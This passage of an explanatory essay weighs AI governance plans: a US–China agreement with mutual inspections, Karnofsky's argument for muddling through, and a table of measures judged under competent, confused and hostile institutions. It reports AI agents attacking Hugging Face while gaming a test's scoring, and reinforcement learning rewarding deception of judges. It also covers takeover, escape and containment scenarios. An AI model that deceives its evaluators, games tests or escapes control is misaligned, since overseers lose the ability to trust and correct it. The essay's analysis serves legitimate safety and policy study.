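
The team also doubts that the agreement would last. In the discussion of Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026), one member put the chance that it would dissolve or badly degrade by 2040 at about 50%. The same person gave a secret project about a 10% chance of reaching AI better than top human experts without detection by then. If the two dangers are independent, a signed agreement would avoid both about 45% of the time. If the chance of the two governments signing it were 10%, an invented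 figure, the whole plan would be completed less than 5% of the time.

The 50% estimate helps explain the hurry. If the agreement began in 2029 and its chance of failing were the same every year, that chance would be about 6%, and only about one agreement in five would last 25 years. But agreements don't always weaken with age. Governments tightened the ozone treaty as they gained experience, and an AI agreement that plainly worked might also win support.

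Estimates such as Greenblatt's 7% need care for the same reason. If that figure assumes the ten years actually happen, but half of all agreements fail early and leave a risk of, say, 30%, the risk after signing is about 18%.

A failed agreement could also make things worse. Tom Davidson criticises Plan A for piling up "dry tinder", because it lets the number of chips grow while holding back better training methods. If the agreement broke down, each country could turn a huge stock of chips over to a race. Plan A's answer includes the threat that each side would destroy the other's chips. Other readers prefer to restrict chips and worry less about methods, and one of them thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Plan A's counterargument is that new methods leak to secret projects and chips don't, so a large legal stock of chips keeps cheats far behind.

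The better design therefore depends on whether cheating or collapse is the greater danger. By the team's own figures, collapse is five times as likely as cheating, which seems to favour Davidson. But limiting the legal stock would also make cheating more likely to succeed.

China's consent is another weak point. Mowshowitz quotes critics who think China would accept equality but never an agreement that kept America ahead, and that America would insist on staying ahead. If they are right, no agreement would be acceptable to both countries. Mowshowitz replies that many agreements looked impossible until a crisis made them attractive, and that few people in January 2020 would have believed that months of lockdown were coming.

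Richard Ngo, who helped improve the scenario, calls it an optimistic forecast and says readers can't easily tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. American politics is a good example, since a wise government still has to make a long series of difficult decisions after the treaty. Alexander admits that readers may wonder where the political will comes from, and says the authors' "excuse" is that trustworthy AI forecasters advise voters and politicians. So the plan relies on AI to make institutions competent while those institutions are still finding out whether they can trust AI. *Additional research for Plan A* lists American governance among the parts its authors are especially unsure about.

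Some critics reject the premise. One commenter thought that millions of AI systems as able as the mathematician John von Neumann would escape any political control, however good the inspections were. Another wanted to punish researchers for spreading new methods, because one might allow superintelligence to run on modest hardware. At the other extreme, many readers don't expect superintelligence soon. Mowshowitz does, but he agrees that people who don't should oppose Plan A, since they would be making sacrifices to guard against a danger they don't believe in.

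### Karnofsky's case for muddling through

Karnofsky thinks humanity might avoid takeover without a plan like this. In *Success without dignity*, he imagines that the groups working on takeover risk stop growing in size and influence and discover nothing very surprising. He still sees a "nontrivial" chance (defined in a footnote as more than 10%) of avoiding takeover.

He first considers how the earliest AI of roughly human ability could turn out to be safe through measures that a company could take without caring about takeover. Companies might train AI "watchdogs" to find the best arguments that other AI systems are dangerous, and have human judges examine a random selection in depth. They might attack their own models to find faults, if only to avoid lawsuits. With some luck, they might also learn to discourage dishonesty directly by training a model on its internal states.

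Somebody else might still build a stronger and less safe system. But by then, large numbers of safe AI systems could help by finding an alignment method that needs few resources and also works on stronger AI, or by demonstrating the danger so convincingly that governments enforce strict standards. They might also become so good at repairing security flaws that people could contain even a very capable AI.

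Karnofsky considers three common objections. AI might go far beyond human ability before anyone has aligned a human-level system. Even human-level AI might have ambitious aims of its own. And a few misaligned systems might do fatal damage even if safe ones greatly outnumber them. He finds each objection plausible but less than 50% likely to be right. If each had an independent 40% chance of being right, there would be a 22% chance that all three were wrong, which is enough for his modest claim.

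One of his reasons for hope has weakened since 2023. He was reassured that the best models had gone through very little reinforcement learning, which can reward an AI for deceiving whoever judges its work, though he guessed this would change. Developers now use far more of it, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face largely while trying to work out how a test would score them.

Karnofsky's claim also allows for a high risk of takeover, since it would hold even if the chance of avoiding takeover were only 15%. Greenblatt's 75% risk under Plan E implies a 25% chance of avoiding takeover with almost no effort, so the two may not disagree. Karnofsky disagrees more with people who think failure is nearly certain unless something extraordinary happens.

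He describes this as a disagreement about where humanity stands on a "logistic success curve", an S-shaped curve that relates effort to the chance of success. The same effort raises that chance much more in the middle of the curve than at the bottom. On a standard curve, a step that raises a 1% chance to under 3% would raise a 27% chance to 50%. Someone who thinks humanity is at the bottom will therefore look for a way to change the whole situation, such as a worldwide halt, while someone who thinks it is near the middle will value many small improvements.

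Karnofsky therefore recommends a "playbook" of useful work instead of one plan that has to succeed. Its four parts are alignment research, standards and monitoring, successful and careful AI companies, and better information security. He thinks each could help even if the others went badly. Helping careful companies is the most disputed part, because it also helps them race. Karnofsky has disclosed that his wife is the president of Anthropic and owns a significant stake in it.

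### Choosing measures without knowing the institutions

A measure that works well when run by a competent institution may be useless under a confused one and harmful under a hostile one. Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) warn in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that poorly designed control of computing power could threaten privacy and concentrate power. Plan A partly guards against this because it gives each government's inspectors access to the other's sites. A country that controlled its chips alone would not have this check.

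Putting all advanced work into one national project has a similar weakness. It would end the race between American companies, but it would also give plotters a single target. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends response plans for the theft of a model and for a power grab from inside, as well as a team that measures the risk at each stage and is separate from the people who manage that risk. These measures would help a confused leadership, but a hostile one could ignore the plans or appoint its friends to the team.

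Even alignment research can backfire, since an AI that reliably obeys its operator will also obey an operator who wants to become a dictator. Tests for hidden loyalties don't have this problem if the operator isn't the only one running them.

The table shows how these arguments apply to the main proposals, assuming people can still detect and stop the AI. If AI were already far beyond human ability, only measures that prevented its development would have made much difference.

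| Measure | Competent institutions | Confused institutions | Hostile institutions | Helps under all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China limits with mutual inspection | Buy years for safety work | Buy time, though officials may waste it or lift the limits too early | May entrench both governments; foreign inspectors are a partial check | No |
| Chip controls run by one government | Keep dangerous training in known places | Help if the rules are simple | Let leaders shut out rivals and watch citizens | No |
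| A single national AI project | Ends the domestic race | Makes one mistake affect everything | Makes a coup easier | No |
| Voluntary company pauses | Give time to fix known faults | Come late, because staff misread the signs | Do nothing | No |
| Research that makes AI follow its operator | Lowers the risk of misalignment | Helps if it is cheap and easy to use | Gives plotters obedient AI | No |
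| Outside auditors with access to models, staff and messages | Catch what insiders miss | Help most, by connecting separate warnings | Can expose hidden loyalties | Yes, if the company can't choose or silence them |
| Compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Spread lessons quickly | Get warnings past managers who dismiss them | Make plots harder to hide | Yes, if reports go to more than one body |
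| Strong computer security | Stops theft and escape | Limits the damage from mistakes | Stops leaders from secretly altering models | Yes, if it applies to executives too |
| Better defences against disease and hacking | Make an attack less likely to succeed | Give people time to recover | Protect the public from some attacks | Yes, if no single supplier controls them |
| Shutdown plans and regular drills | Make a quick stop possible | Tell staff what to do when they are unsure | Could let one leader disable everyone else's AI | Only if several bodies share control |
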